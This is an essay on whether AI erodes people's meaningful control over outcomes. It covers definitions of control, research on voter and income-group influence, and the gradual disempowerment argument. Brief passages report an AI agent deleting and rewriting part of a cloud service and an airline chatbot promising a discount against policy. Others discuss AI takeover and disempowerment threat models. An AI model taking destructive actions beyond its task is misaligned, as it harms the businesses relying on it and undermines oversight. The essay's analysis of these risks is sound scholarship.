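# Whether AI systems reduce people's meaningful control over outcomes

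## What it means to have control over an outcome

AI systems write software, score credit applications, flag welfare claims and choose much of what people see online. Some, known as AI agents, carry out tasks over many steps and take actions as well as giving answers. Researchers and governments have begun to ask whether people will still be able to decide what happens to them and their societies, and to make it happen. In public discussion, "loss of control" usually has the narrower meaning of a powerful AI system that its makers can no longer restrain. The wider worry also covers a patient, town or country that can no longer achieve its aims, whether or not any AI system has escaped its makers' control. Some people expect a slow loss of influence, some expect AI to give people more control than they have ever had, and some say that people never had control and so cannot lose it. They disagree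 partly about facts and forecasts, and partly about what "control" means.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is any state of the world that someone wants. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun rises whatever anyone does. A lottery winner doesn't control the draw either, because luck is not reliable. What counts as attainable also changes over time. For most of history nobody could sensibly plan to put a person on the moon, but by the middle of the twentieth century a government could.

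Control in this sense always belongs to someone and concerns some goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is the system of people, tools and rules that someone uses to pursue it. The function returns "yes" if the system gives a good chance of success, though in practice the answer comes in degrees. The same person can get a "yes" for one goal and a "no" for another, even when one goal is part of the other.

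Chin and colleagues' definition lets the context and whoever sets the goal determine what is "plausible" and "reliable", so people can appear to be in control because they want very little. A town that has given up on having a hospital and asks only for an ambulance that usually turns up could meet the definition. Chin and colleagues partly address this problem by ranking goals, so that dropping a lower goal counts as a loss when a higher one (here, the town's health) suffers for it. Any claim that people have gained or lost control must still account for the goals they have abandoned as well as the ones they reach.

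### Four requirements, in one town

Chin and colleagues list four things anyone needs to be in control. Suppose a small town wants to keep its hospital open.

The town must be able to set goals and to change them. A deadlocked council cannot set goals, and even a council that works well may fail to change them when it needs to. If no surgeon will move to the town, for example, the council might be able to keep the emergency department by giving up overnight surgery, but might lose the whole hospital if it insists on the full service. Chin and colleagues give the similar example of a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road to the airport and so misses the whole holiday. Goals can also drift. The council may start out caring about residents' health and end up caring only that the hospital doesn't close during its term.

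The town also needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides, acts, and then senses again because its action has changed the situation. Any stage can fail. If the council relies on last year's admission figures, it may miss a collapse this year, and a survey run through a phone app will miss many of the oldest residents, who probably need the hospital most. Even with good figures, the council may have so many options that it fails to choose. It may also decide well but act too late, raising pay after the nurses have left.

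Holding something steady requires a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety in 1956. A heating system that copes with frost may fail in a blizzard, and even a powerful one will fail if its thermostat takes readings too rarely. A hospital may manage an ordinary winter but be overwhelmed when influenza, a burst pipe and a strike come in the same week. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. If the hospital has an empty ward that its own rules forbid it to open, it has spare capacity that it won't use.

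Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole. They can differ without conflicting, as when a nurse works at a hospital purely to pay a mortgage. Problems arise when pursuing one goal undermines the other. A manager whose bonus depends on short waiting times can earn it by sending complicated patients to the next town, which improves the figures but means the hospital is no longer treating the patients it exists to serve. Two departments can also work against each other, with one dismissing staff while the other recruits.

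Alignment and variety trade off against each other. Strict rules keep staff aligned but limit their freedom to improvise when problems arise. The four requirements also overlap. The breakup of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 can be described as a failure of variety, because a rubber seal could not cope with cold, or as a failure of alignment, because pressure to launch often had displaced the goal of launching safely. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different repairs.

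### Meaningful human control

A town might meet all four requirements using software that nobody in it understands. Many people would hesitate to call that control in the full sense. The term they use for full control, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch. In 2012 a US Department of Defense directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes this as arguably the first official reference to human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, pressed for the stronger principle that humans should stay in control of decisions about lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them.

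Control is called "meaningful" because a person can be part of a process without controlling it, as when someone presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a supervisor may be useless when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. The debate over autonomous weapons is unresolved. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross was still urging states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. That same week, the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes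 this to American and Russian opposition.

Diplomats were using the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had a theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one, drawing on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends that idea to cover machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

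One proposed condition for meaningful control is called tracking. It requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system should have behaved differently in the right way. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, since most of the wolves stood in snow. It was tracking the wrong thing and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A program that forecasts demand for a town's hospital could go wrong in the same way if it treated a fall in admissions as a fall in illness, when patients could not get there because the bus had stopped running.

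The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. That person need not be operating the system when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Tracing fails when no one person has both kinds of understanding, even if everyone means well. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

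An outcome can be under meaningful human control and still be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, for example, meets both conditions. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count, or which of their reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow someone's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to follow their more distant ones. An AI agent told to cut the hospital's overtime bill might do so by leaving the night shift short-staffed, even though the council wanted the savings only to keep the hospital going.

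### Control over an AI system and control over outcomes

In most writing about AI, "loss of control" means that people can no longer constrain or oversee an AI system. Chin and colleagues reply that people mostly care about other things, such as food and friendship, and can gain or lose control over those independently of their control over AI systems.

A company can keep control over an AI system and still lose some control over outcomes, as happened at Klarna, a payments company. In 2024 Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for staff. Klarna let its workforce shrink. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and began hiring again. Nothing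 suggests that the assistant disobeyed instructions, but Klarna had less control over whether customers with unusual problems got help, because its service lacked the variety of responses those problems required. The evidence comes from company statements and press reports, so it is hard to say how far quality fell. It seems clear that the company recovered because it could still reverse its decision and there were still people to hire.

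People can also lose control of a lower-level outcome while keeping control of a higher-level one. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. The airline had lost control of what its chatbot told customers, but it could still run its business. Chin and colleagues give the examples of a shepherd who steers the flock without commanding each sheep, and a delivery company that sends a second truck when a driver loses the first. Higher-level goals survive lower-level failures as long as something limits the effects of the failure, which doesn't always happen. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, and the businesses that relied on it faced an outage of more than 13 hours.

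People can lose control of an outcome even to AI systems that aren't their own. Fake evidence is easy to generate with AI but hard for a court to check, so a court can lose control of its own work without delegating any of it.

If control over outcomes is what matters, giving up control over an AI system might sometimes be worthwhile. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could increase their effective control of their situation by handing decisions to an aligned AI, one that does what the people it serves want. This is plausible when the AI only pursues goals that people have set. It is harder to defend if the AI also comes to choose the goals and people cannot take that role back, because they would then no longer decide which outcomes to pursue, even if the outcomes were good for them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is roughly right that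 delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Chin and colleagues allow that AI systems might one day create disturbances too large for any human institution to handle. The distinction between controlling systems and controlling outcomes would then stop being useful, because people who lost control of the systems would also lose control of the outcomes.

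### Whose control, and what kind of loss

Whether humans are in control can only be answered once we specify which humans. Chin and colleagues distinguish between individuals, organised groups, and humanity as a whole. An individual sets goals within a single mind. An organised group, such as a company or a state, has members with goals of their own. Humanity has no council or agreed list of aims, and its goals emerge from what billions of people and their institutions do. Humanity can still act, as it did when scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible. The bans took effect, and the layer has been recovering.

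Control over an outcome can increase at one level, such as the individual, while decreasing at another, such as the organisation. A driver who steals a truckload of parcels carries out his own plan, but his employer loses control of its deliveries. A health ministry that closes a town's hospital to save three others may achieve its goal while the town's residents lose control over their local care. Everyone can also lose control at once. By late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that businesses access through software interfaces, so one fault could disable many firms at the same time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI can weaken humanity's influence over the economy, culture and the state, without an abrupt takeover.

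Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways people can lose control. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not, even if the systems never use it. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These losses need not occur together. People might, for example, live in comfort but have no say in where their society is going.

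The distinction between power over others and the power to do things matters for the argument that more powerful AI must mean less powerful people. Gaining power over others requires that someone be dominated, but one party can become able to do more without anyone else losing out. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich, and the patients gain as well. Bales therefore thinks it is a mistake to infer human disempowerment directly from the growing abilities of AI systems. The systems would also have to, for instance, take resources that people need or use their abilities to gain power over people.

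## How much control people have over governments and markets now

Judging whether AI reduces people's control requires knowing how much they have without it. Democracies let citizens vote, and markets let them choose where to shop and work, but neither guarantees that anyone gets what they want. Political scientists and economists have measured some of this control, mostly in the United States, and they still disagree about the results.

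### One vote

In the simplest model of an election, n people each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin. One more voter then decides the result only if the others tie. The chance of a tie is the number of ways to split n people into equal halves, divided by 2ⁿ, the number of ways they could all vote. For large n, this is about √(2/(πn)). With a million voters, it is roughly 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250.

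Treating voters as coin-tossers greatly overstates the chance that one vote decides an election. A million coin-tossers usually split within a tenth of a percentage point of even, and real electorates seldom do. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of favouring one candidate, the chance of a tie drops below 1 in 10⁸⁰. Both calculations wrongly assume we know exactly how the electorate leans. If we think a candidate could get anything from 45% to 55% of the vote, with every result equally likely, there are about 100,000 possible counts. One of them is a tie, so an extra vote has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election.

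The philosopher Toby Ord has a short proof that the chance of one vote deciding an election can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters, as long as the election has a single level and isn't a foregone conclusion. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) reports that the proof assumes only that the forecast has a single peak. Roughly, if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning and the peak lies on the favourite's side, then the underdog's narrow wins are more likely than its larger ones, and a tie is at least as likely as the average underdog win. With n voters, about n/2 results share that 10%, so the chance of a tie is at least 0.2/n, or 1 in 5 million for a million voters.

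In US presidential elections, the states choose the electors who choose the president. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) therefore multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would tie in that case. Using polls from shortly before the 2008 election, they estimated that one vote had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency on average, and about a 1 in 10 million chance in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. The coin-tossing model would have given about 1 in 14,000 for a single national ballot of 130 million people.

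A voter with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election does not control its result alone. Voting may still be worthwhile because, as Ord points out, the total benefit of a better government grows with the number of people it governs, which offsets the shrinking chance of bringing it about. But any control voters have over a large election is collective. In the example with 100,000 possible counts, ten thousand people who agreed to vote the same way would have about a 10% chance of deciding the result.

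### Whose preferences governments follow

Elections could still give the public as a whole a good deal of control. The best-known evidence against this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

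Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens, taken alone, predicted US policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they put the views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and news headlines called the United States an oligarchy.

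Middle-income and affluent people want much the same things, so a regression has trouble separating the influence of one group from that of the other. Their support for the proposals correlates at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for errors that the two estimates share. Bashir (2015) tested the problem by generating artificial data in which average citizens did have influence, then running a similar analysis. Even when their true coefficient was 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the estimate was essentially zero in over 20% of runs. A result near zero is therefore much weaker evidence that average citizens have no influence, though the test doesn't show that they have any.

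Bashir also found that nobody in the data gets their way very reliably. A change happened 47% of the time when at least 80% of middle-income people wanted it, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the affluent did. Gilens and Page's full model explains less than a tenth of the variation in what the government did.

A more direct approach is to look at who wins when the middle and the rich disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 89.6% of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rich did better at getting change, with 37% of the proposals that only they favoured passing, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured. Their wins didn't all lean the same way politically. For example, they got wider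 access to the abortion pill RU-486, which the middle didn't want. The poor did slightly worse than either group, mostly because the others blocked policies that the poor wanted.

In a 2020 comparison of methods, Bowman found that win rates change a lot depending on how disagreement is defined (cited in Persson and Sundell, 2023, *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*). Bowman's own conclusion was closer to Gilens and Page's, with the preferences of the wealthy affecting policy in a way that other people's did not.

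People can also get the policies they want without controlling them. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), looked at proposals on which middle-income and affluent support differed by more than ten percentage points. The two groups' support still correlated at 0.68, because the proposals that the middle liked best were usually the ones that the affluent liked best. Policy would therefore be about the same whether politicians followed only the middle or only the affluent. Enns concludes that there is less room for unequal representation than people had thought. Gilens replied that such "democracy by coincidence" is insufficient, and on the question of control Gilens seems right. A person who gets a policy only because richer people also want it has no control over it, and would discover this only if the two groups wanted different policies.

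Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalysed the same data and found a mistake in another line of evidence. Gilens had also separately analysed the proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than ten points, and support among the poor seemed to make no difference to which of them passed. Enns noticed that the proposals the poor like more than the affluent do tend to have higher support among the poor, but pass less often, than those the affluent like more. Within each group, proposals with more support from the poor are more likely to pass. When Gilens pooled the groups, the difference between them cancelled out this pattern, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Once Enns allowed for that difference, the coefficient for support among the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.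 Other researchers using the uncorrected method had found that US policy ignored the preferences of women, who are more than half the population.

Enns doesn't conclude that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. In a simulation where the government ignored the poor, the corrected method still showed them having influence, because their views resemble those of the affluent. So we can't tell from the data which income group the government listens to. The data are more informative about the public as a whole. With every measure on the same scale, the coefficient was 3.11 for general public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, and the difference between the first two is not statistically significant.

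One inequality remains after the correction. At a given level of support among the poor, the odds that a proposal passes are about three times as high when the affluent like it more than the poor do. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), Gelman suggested to Enns that this sounds close to what people had understood Gilens to be saying all along. Enns doubts that it is an advantage for the affluent, since it also raises the chance of policies that most of them oppose. For example, in 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Enns suspects that the cause may be something else, perhaps the influence of the very rich or the politicians' own views. The cause matters less for the question of control than for their dispute, because proposals that appeal more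 to the poor are less likely to become law whatever the reason.

None of these figures describe the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile in 2022 had an income of just over $155,000, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gelman and Enns agree that influence probably increases a lot above that income, but Gilens's data can't show by how much. Surveys also tend to cover only proposals that someone has already managed to get discussed.

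European democracies show a similar pattern. Persson and Sundell matched about 3,000 proposals in thirty countries between 1978 and 2017 with what governments did over the following five years. On average, 53.7% of low-income people agreed with the outcome, compared with 55.1% of middle-income and 57.1% of high-income people. The gap is small, but it favoured the rich in 92% of the years and in almost every country. They found no link between the size of the gap and economic inequality, rules on disclosing campaign donations, union membership or turnout. Agreement varied more between countries than between income groups within a country. Low-income people agreed with about 58% of outcomes in Denmark and Portugal, but with just over half in Switzerland, despite its many referendums.

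Averages over decades can hide the control voters exercise by changing the government. López-Yagüe's *The Median, the Partisan, and the Rich* covered 20 European countries from 1985 to 2018. It found that on social spending, left-wing governments responded to lower-income groups, while right-wing governments sided with higher-income ones. Research by Agustin Markarian and colleagues, which he discusses with Grossmann in *Which groups win policy under each party?*, found that different groups get their way under Democrats than under Republicans. Elections therefore seem to affect whose views count, even if no single voter can change the result.

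### Companies, employers and the option of leaving

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that companies in a market economy make decisions with public consequences, such as where to build factories and how many people to employ. A government can forbid companies to do things, but it can't easily order them to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. Because voters punish governments for recessions, officials look after the needs of business even when nobody lobbies them. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business. It is a form of leverage, the ability to change what another party does by giving or withholding something it needs. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom added that the punishment for policies that hurt business is automatic. If a new tax makes investment less profitable, firms invest less and people lose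 their jobs, even if no executive meant to influence anyone.

If Lindblom is right, studies that compare policy with the stated positions of interest groups understate the power of business, because politicians may drop an idea that would frighten investors before any group has to oppose it. But this leverage has limits. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) describes how American companies lost a series of fights over pollution and consumer safety in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Different companies also want different policies, and a threat to leave the country is more believable from a software firm than from the owner of a mine.

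People have some leverage over companies. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two responses to bad treatment by a company, an organisation or a state: exit, which means leaving for an alternative, and voice, which means complaining, organising or voting for a change. A shopper who leaves a bad supermarket for a better one gets better groceries at once, even though the old supermarket won't notice the loss, whereas a voter who switches parties gets the same government as everyone else. Exit therefore gives individuals a kind of control that voting doesn't, provided they have an alternative they can afford. It doesn't help much with things people can't buy individually, such as clean air.

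Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service moved their goods to the roads, so the railway lost its most troublesome critics. It could do without their money because the state covered its losses. A town trying to keep its hospital open could have the same problem. Residents with cars can go to the next town for treatment, and they may be the people who would have led the campaign.

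Most workers' control over their pay depends heavily on being able to leave for another job. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a firm that paid slightly less than the going rate would lose all its staff. Real firms lose only some of them, because people may not hear about better jobs or may not want to move house for one. Economists summarise this with an elasticity, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which a firm's workforce grows if it pays 1% more. A profit-maximising firm will pay each worker ε/(1 + ε) of what the last worker adds to its revenue, which is 80% if ε is 4.

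The US Treasury's *The State of Labor Market Competition* (2022) reviewed the research and concluded that employers' power lowers wages by roughly 20% compared with a fully competitive market. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022), estimated that workers at the average American manufacturing plant receive 65 cents of each extra dollar they generate. Such estimates vary widely by method and industry, but they suggest that employers have considerable power over wages. They also suggest that this power is limited, because a firm that cut pay much further would lose workers it wanted to keep.

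### Whether people can lose control they never had

Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for the view that people cannot lose control because they never had it. Applied to politics and the economy, this view might seem to undermine the worry that AI will reduce people's control. On this argument, having control over an outcome means being able to bring it about reliably. Ordinary people can't reliably bring about laws, investment or higher wages, so they have no control over these things to lose.

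The evidence supports much of this argument, at least for individuals and national politics. A single American voter has almost no chance of choosing the president. Low-income Europeans see outcomes they agree with only slightly more than half the time, and some of that agreement may be coincidence. By design, constitutions also stop even large majorities from doing certain things.

But control comes in degrees, and the argument treats it as all or nothing. A union that wins half its disputes has more control than one that wins none. On Enns's figures, US policy follows public opinion about as closely as it follows the positions of business groups. This correlation doesn't prove that opinion shapes policy, but it would be hard to explain if the public had no influence. A group that gets its way in 47% of disagreements could still lose much of its control, for example if that share fell to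 10%.

In the decades around 1900, southern US states used poll taxes, literacy tests and other devices to stop Black citizens from voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders and found that disenfranchisement reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23%, with no significant effect on white schools. This suggests that Black voters still had some control over government before disenfranchisement, despite fraud and violence at the polls.

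People can also lose control without losing any legal rights. About a third of American employees belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, and about a tenth do now. Workers can still join a union, but a much smaller share of them have an organised voice at work.

These cases show that weak and unequal control can shrink, but not that AI will shrink it. The same inequalities support opposite expectations. Someone who expects little change can point out that the rich have had a slight edge in nearly every year and country that Persson and Sundell studied, under very different institutions, and that many people have still lived well. If ordinary people's influence was always modest, a change in who has the most influence might leave them roughly where they were. But the gap was no smaller where unions were strong, turnout was high or parties had to disclose their donors. That is grounds for alarm,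 because it isn't obvious what would limit the gap if it began to widen.

The more reasonable expectation depends on why people with little influence get as much as they do. If governments respond to them because they vote and organise, they could keep much of what they have as long as elections work. If they do well mainly because richer people happen to want the same things, or because companies and states need their work, they could lose what they have if richer people's wishes change or their work is no longer needed.

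## Why being needed gives people leverage, and how AI could remove it

Employers pay wages because they need people to work, and governments need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and mostly obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of why economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do. If AI can supply what people now supply, that reason for serving them will weaken, even if nobody seizes power and every AI system follows its instructions.

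### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures broadly produce what people want. They don't claim that these institutions are just or satisfy everyone.

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why institutions tend to serve people's interests. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also need people's work and thinking to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. A government that lets its workers starve, for instance, will soon lose tax revenue and soldiers. The researchers suspect that the second influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

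If AI takes over most work, institutions will need people less. People will also find it harder to influence institutions deliberately, because a strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers' work, and a boycott only hurts a company whose customers have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, such as polluting a river to save money, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees do. When people lose influence in one part of society, they can then lose it in others, as when companies spend their profits on changing the law. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up unable to influence outcomes or, at worst, to secure food and shelter.

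Competition could cause people to lose this leverage even if nobody wants that. A firm that has staff check every decision may lose customers to a firm that lets AI decide, and a government that relies on human soldiers may fear falling behind rivals that use AI. People also have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers turn to AI sooner.

Machines have been displacing workers for more than two centuries, and most of those workers' descendants found other jobs, usually better paid. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could differ from earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complex work around them. AI could do that work too. Their argument depends on a forecast that AI will become a cheaper and better substitute for people at nearly everything, rather than just making them more productive.

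In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while automation spreads and then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. A plausible reason is that as long as a few tasks still need people, those tasks hold up everything else, so the people who can do them may have more leverage than ever. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore fit the argument about as well as falling ones, which makes it hard to test early.

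### When those in power give way

A simple inequality captures the mechanism. Let c be the cost to those in power of conceding a demand, p the chance that people will stop cooperating if they don't get it, and L the loss to those in power if that happens. If those in power care only about these costs, they concede when

p × L > c.

L is a measure of dependence, the amount that one party loses if another stops cooperating.

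Suppose a mining town wants the government to keep its hospital open, which would cost 10 million. If the government refuses, there is a 30% chance that the miners will strike, and a strike would cost it 50 million. The expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × 50 = 15 million, so the government pays for the hospital. Now suppose AI-run machinery could keep part of the mine working, so a strike would cost only 20 million. The expected loss falls to 0.3 × 20 = 6 million, so the government lets the hospital close.

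The machinery doesn't have to replace all the miners to have this effect. If it can replace a share r of the lost work, the expected loss is 15 × (1 − r) million, which drops below 10 million once r passes one third. The chance of a strike would probably fall too, because miners who know that machines can do their work have less reason to risk their jobs. AI could also increase people's leverage, for example by helping strangers organise.

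Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withdraw their cooperation and survive doing so. Slave owners in the American South depended heavily on the people they enslaved, so L was very large, but the owners used violence to keep p close to zero.

People who aren't needed can still get what they want. Most rich countries support citizens who are too old or ill to work, partly because voters think it right and partly because old people vote. We can add a term b for everything else that discourages refusal, such as conscience, the law and the next election. Those in power then concede when p × L + b > c. In the mining town after automation, a b of 5 million is enough to save the hospital, since 6 million plus 5 million is more than 10 million. AI could also lower c. If it halved the cost of running the hospital, the government would keep it open even with b at zero.

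This suggests that people who are no longer needed would tend to keep what others can easily give them and lose what others would have to sacrifice to provide. Medicine and entertainment might become very cheap, but anyone who shared political power would still have less of it. The result would be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have a shrinking share of influence. They fear absolute disempowerment if necessities become expensive, for example because AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

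### Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials

A group's leverage depends on how hard it is to replace. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. This could have grounded most of the country's flights, but the government had prepared for it. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who stayed at work kept more than half of the flights running, and President Reagan dismissed over 11,000 strikers. AI could give many employers a permanent backup like this. Kulveit and colleagues add that it would help harmful industries, which could get competent work done without persuading anyone to join them.

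Taxpayers' leverage works more slowly. One person who refuses to pay tax will get a court summons and no concession. But a government that lives on taxes from work has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to pay, since it would find it very expensive to collect every tax by force. According to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, governments get more revenue from taxes on labour than from any other source. They quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that a government can raise by taxing labour:

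(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is about 46% of GDP. If capital receives 90%, the maximum is less than 10%.

A government in that position could tax AI instead, and Irwin and colleagues propose a charge on its use. This would protect public services, but the government's income would no longer depend on whether its citizens could work. Sales taxes wouldn't restore citizens' leverage if citizens were spending money the government had given them. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, the government would then have leverage over its citizens, who would need its payments to live. AI companies might also move their profits to countries with low taxes, as Irwin and colleagues fear. Many governments would then lose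 their old revenue without gaining any from AI, which would leave both them and their citizens weaker.

A government that depends on soldiers and police can't badly mistreat the groups it recruits them from, and the recruits may refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. When Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese leadership found other commanders. But a ruler who needs thousands of people to obey is more exposed to refusal than one who needs a few dozen technicians to run autonomous weapons. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest before it grows, which would reduce p for everybody else too.

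Officials can also refuse to cooperate. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920 and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to hand over money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. If AI agents had run the ministries and the bank, the result might have depended on who controlled the agents.

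Governments have good reasons to automate this work. AI systems don't take bribes, and they can apply rules more consistently than tired clerks. But the independence that lets officials act corruptly also lets them refuse unlawful orders. Developers could build AI systems that refuse such orders too, but the people who design and can alter those systems would then decide which orders count as unlawful.

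### War, revolt and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) argued that war forced European rulers to bargain with their subjects. Rulers needed money and men, and those who could provide both demanded assemblies, courts and eventually political rights in return. Rulers who could raise armies without bargaining conceded less. The Russian tsars, for instance, fought large wars with conscripted serfs supplied by landlords. Tilly also noted that many twentieth-century governments got weapons and money from foreign powers, so their armies grew strong without much bargaining at home. AI could similarly let governments get what they need without bargaining with their citizens.

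Tilly's argument is a broad interpretation of a thousand years of history, so it is difficult to check. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a narrower claim, that elites extended the vote when they feared revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested this claim in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, using European countries between 1820 and 1938. They couldn't observe how much a government feared revolution, so they used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a proxy. Those events could inspire people at home and alarm their rulers without being caused by local politics.

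Aidt and Jensen found that one more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform, which would raise a 5% chance of reform to about 8%. They allowed for income, education, inequality, war and other possible causes. They calculate that unmeasured causes would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the main result. This is fairly good evidence that fear of revolt contributed to reform, though other things did too. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, for example, have argued that part of the British elite wanted a wider franchise because it would make politicians compete by offering public services, such as clean water, instead of favours.

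A threat of revolution differs from a threat to stop working. Strikers rely on what they can withhold, whereas revolutionaries rely on the damage they can do, and people whom nobody needs can still do damage. AI would weaken this second threat mainly by making repression cheaper. In Aidt and Jensen's model, the elite prefers sharing power to repression if

σ > d / (1 − β),

where σ is the cost of repressing a revolt, d is what the elite loses in each period under democracy, and β is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. The right-hand side is the total cost of sharing power for good. If d is 1 and β is 0.95, this total is 20. An elite facing a repression cost of 25 would extend the vote. If AI surveillance cut that cost to 15, it would repress instead.

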